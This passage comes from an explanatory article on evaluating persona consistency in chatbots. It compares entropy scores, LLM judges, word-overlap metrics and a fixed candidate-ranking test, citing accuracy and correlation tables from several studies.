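Here $p(x)$ is the share of texts with label $x$, and $n$ is the number of possible labels. If all five texts are "happy", the entropy is 0, which is perfect consistency. With four "happy" and one "sad", it is 0.72. A neutral text counts half towards each label, so five neutral texts give 1, the worst possible score.

Political personas looked less consistent than happy or sad ones, partly because some questions gave little reason to mention politics. The same replies would have scored well on prompt-to-line consistency. Both scoring rules are valid, but a reader who sees only the word "consistency" in two papers could easily draw opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

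### Testing the judges with fixed labels

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the ranking test to evaluate the judge instead of the chatbot. The labels are fixed, and the judge has to give the right option the highest score. The options concern personality and style, such as whether a reply suits a very agreeable person, rather than facts like owning a dog.

In the easy set, the judge scores one reply against two opposite profiles, such as high and low openness. In the hard set, it scores the right combination of profile and reply along with two similar but wrong combinations that involve a different trait. Strict accuracy is the share of groups in which the right option scores higher than every wrong one, so a tie counts as a failure. The pairwise score compares the right option with each wrong one separately and gives half a point for a tie.

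| Judge | Easy, strict | Easy, pairwise | Hard, strict | Hard, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 55.2 | 70.9 | 3.9 | 58.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.8 | 85.9 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 97.0 | 98.5 | 46.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, structured scoring | 97.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 | 80.9 |
| People, 50 groups per set | 98.0 | 99.6 | 75.0 | 90.5 |

GPT-5.4 falls from 97% to 47%, but many of the failures must be ties. The first three judges give whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so two options often get the same score. Llama's 3.9% is far below the 33% that random scores without ties would give, even though its pairwise score is above chance. On the easy set, all of GPT-5.4's failures were ties, because each group has only one wrong option and the pairwise score of 98.5 equals 97.0 plus half of the remaining 3.0.

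Structured scoring separately scores a reply's aim, its attitude towards the other person and its style. It scores each by the probability that the model gives to the label "aligned", then averages the three. These fine-grained scores rarely tie. Qwen with this method beats GPT-5.4 by 22 points on strict accuracy in the hard set, but by less than two on the pairwise score. So most of its lead in strict accuracy probably comes from breaking ties, which is still useful to someone who has to choose between two replies.

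People did better than every language model judge on the hard set, including on the pairwise score. The human strict score of 75% is only roughly comparable with the judges' strict scores, since 75% of 50 groups isn't a whole number and the scoring rule must have differed. Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that the judges score plausible but out-of-character replies too highly.

Some of those replies are arguably in character, though. In one example, a friend asks an agreeable person how it feels to finish a book. In the reply labelled a near miss, the person thanks the friend warmly and offers to take them out to dinner. The source dataset attributes this reply to an extravert, but an agreeable person could easily say it. A judge that rates it highly is wrong only according to the label, much as with the odd contradictions in Dialogue NLI.

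The judges' scores also shifted when the researchers replaced the 5-point scale with a 7-point one or changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

### Judges against word overlap

LLM judges may still be better than the automatic scores they replace. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) re-examined LAPDOG, a chatbot that retrieves short stories similar to its persona and uses them to write its replies. Its developers had reported gains on BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1, which measure word overlap with the gold reply.

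Metrics based on word overlap can give a contradiction a high score. If the gold reply is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", changing "Yes" to "No" gives a BLEU score of 89 out of 100, while a natural paraphrase of a similar sentence gets 3.

Zhang and Traum also found that LAPDOG's code had removed lines from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker. They retrained LAPDOG on the complete conversations, along with a baseline that doesn't use stories. Two people and two language models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, then rated the replies in 20 dialogues from 1 to 5. All four rated the human replies highest (3.96 on average), the baseline second (2.71) and LAPDOG last (2.43), though the gap between the two chatbots could be due to chance.

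The next table shows how strongly the ratings correlate, averaged over the types of reply.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with the other | 0.44 |
| A person with an LLM judge | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| A person with a word-overlap score | −0.01 to 0.19 |

The LLM judges agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. But 0.44 is only moderate agreement, one of the two people was an author, and 20 dialogues give imprecise correlations. The ratings support using an LLM judge in place of BLEU, but because they were for overall quality, they don't show that it can detect contradictions of a persona.

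### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

A judge can give an answer the same score every time and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, score 300 answers to general questions three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. However, their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with each other. Larger models should do better, but repeatability alone can't show whether they do.

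The choice of judge matters too. Kim, Im and colleagues tried 13 models as judges on 200 answers that five people had labelled. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance. The people agreed with each other at 0.885. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them most, at 0.829, and the lowest model reached 0.481. The newer Gemini 3 Flash reached only 0.681, so upgrading to a newer judge could make the scores less accurate. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash based on these same 200 answers, so its 0.829 is probably slightly too high.

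Giving the judge more text doesn't always help. *CLASH* (2026) looked for contradictions in policy documents, where an NLI classifier had an F1 of 0.33 to 0.61 and a two-stage system built on language models had 0.84 to 0.92. The classifier did worst on contradictions that depend on the rest of the document. When the researchers gave a language model a whole document and asked for every contradiction, it found over 90% of them, but fewer than 14% of its reports were correct. A judge with vague instructions might also report many false contradictions in long conversations.

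### Fixed labels or a judge

| | 31-candidate test | Prompt-to-line consistency | PICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | Conversations, candidates and labels | Personas and the judge's instructions | Ten opening questions and the models' instructions |
| Who writes the replies | People | The chatbot | The chatbot |
| Cost | Perplexities of 16,802 short messages | One judge request per line | $0.54 to $1.59 and 14 to 187 minutes per persona |
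| Same score if repeated | Yes | Approximately | Approximately |
| Basis of the verdict | One annotated fact per candidate | The persona and one line | The conversation, without the persona |
| Main source of error | The labelling program | The judge | The judge, the questions and the web search |

The best argument for keeping the ranking test is that only the chatbot changes between runs. If a developer retrains a model and Contradict@1 falls, the cause can't be a different judge, an easier set of questions or a new web page. Results from live tests vary more. When Kim, Im and colleagues drew new personas for one of their groups, its internal consistency went from 0.73 to 0.83. A company can also withdraw or update the judge model, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores.

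At the published averages, interrogating all 80 personas would cost about $80, less than the payment for three of the human participants, so cost is not a strong argument against it. Running the sessions one after another would take about 70 hours, which is acceptable for a final evaluation but not after every change to a model. The ranking test suits frequent checks much better. It also prevents a chatbot from giving an evasive answer, since it has to rank all the candidates.

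The main objection to the ranking test is that its scores are hard to interpret. The contradictions are planted among the candidate replies, many of the labels are probably wrong, and the facts come from one dataset of small talk that has been public since 2018. The test can't be run on many closed models, whereas a language model judge needs only their replies. The test also can't detect a chatbot that drifts from its persona over 50 turns.

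For these reasons, the ranking test makes sense as a quick check on versions of the same open-weight chatbot, but claims about how a chatbot behaves in conversation should be based on actual conversations. If people corrected the candidates' labels, researchers could also use the fixed lists to test judges, as Li, Wei and colleagues did for personality. Before relying on a judge, they could measure how often it misses a contradiction about a dog or a job and how often it flags a harmless reply.
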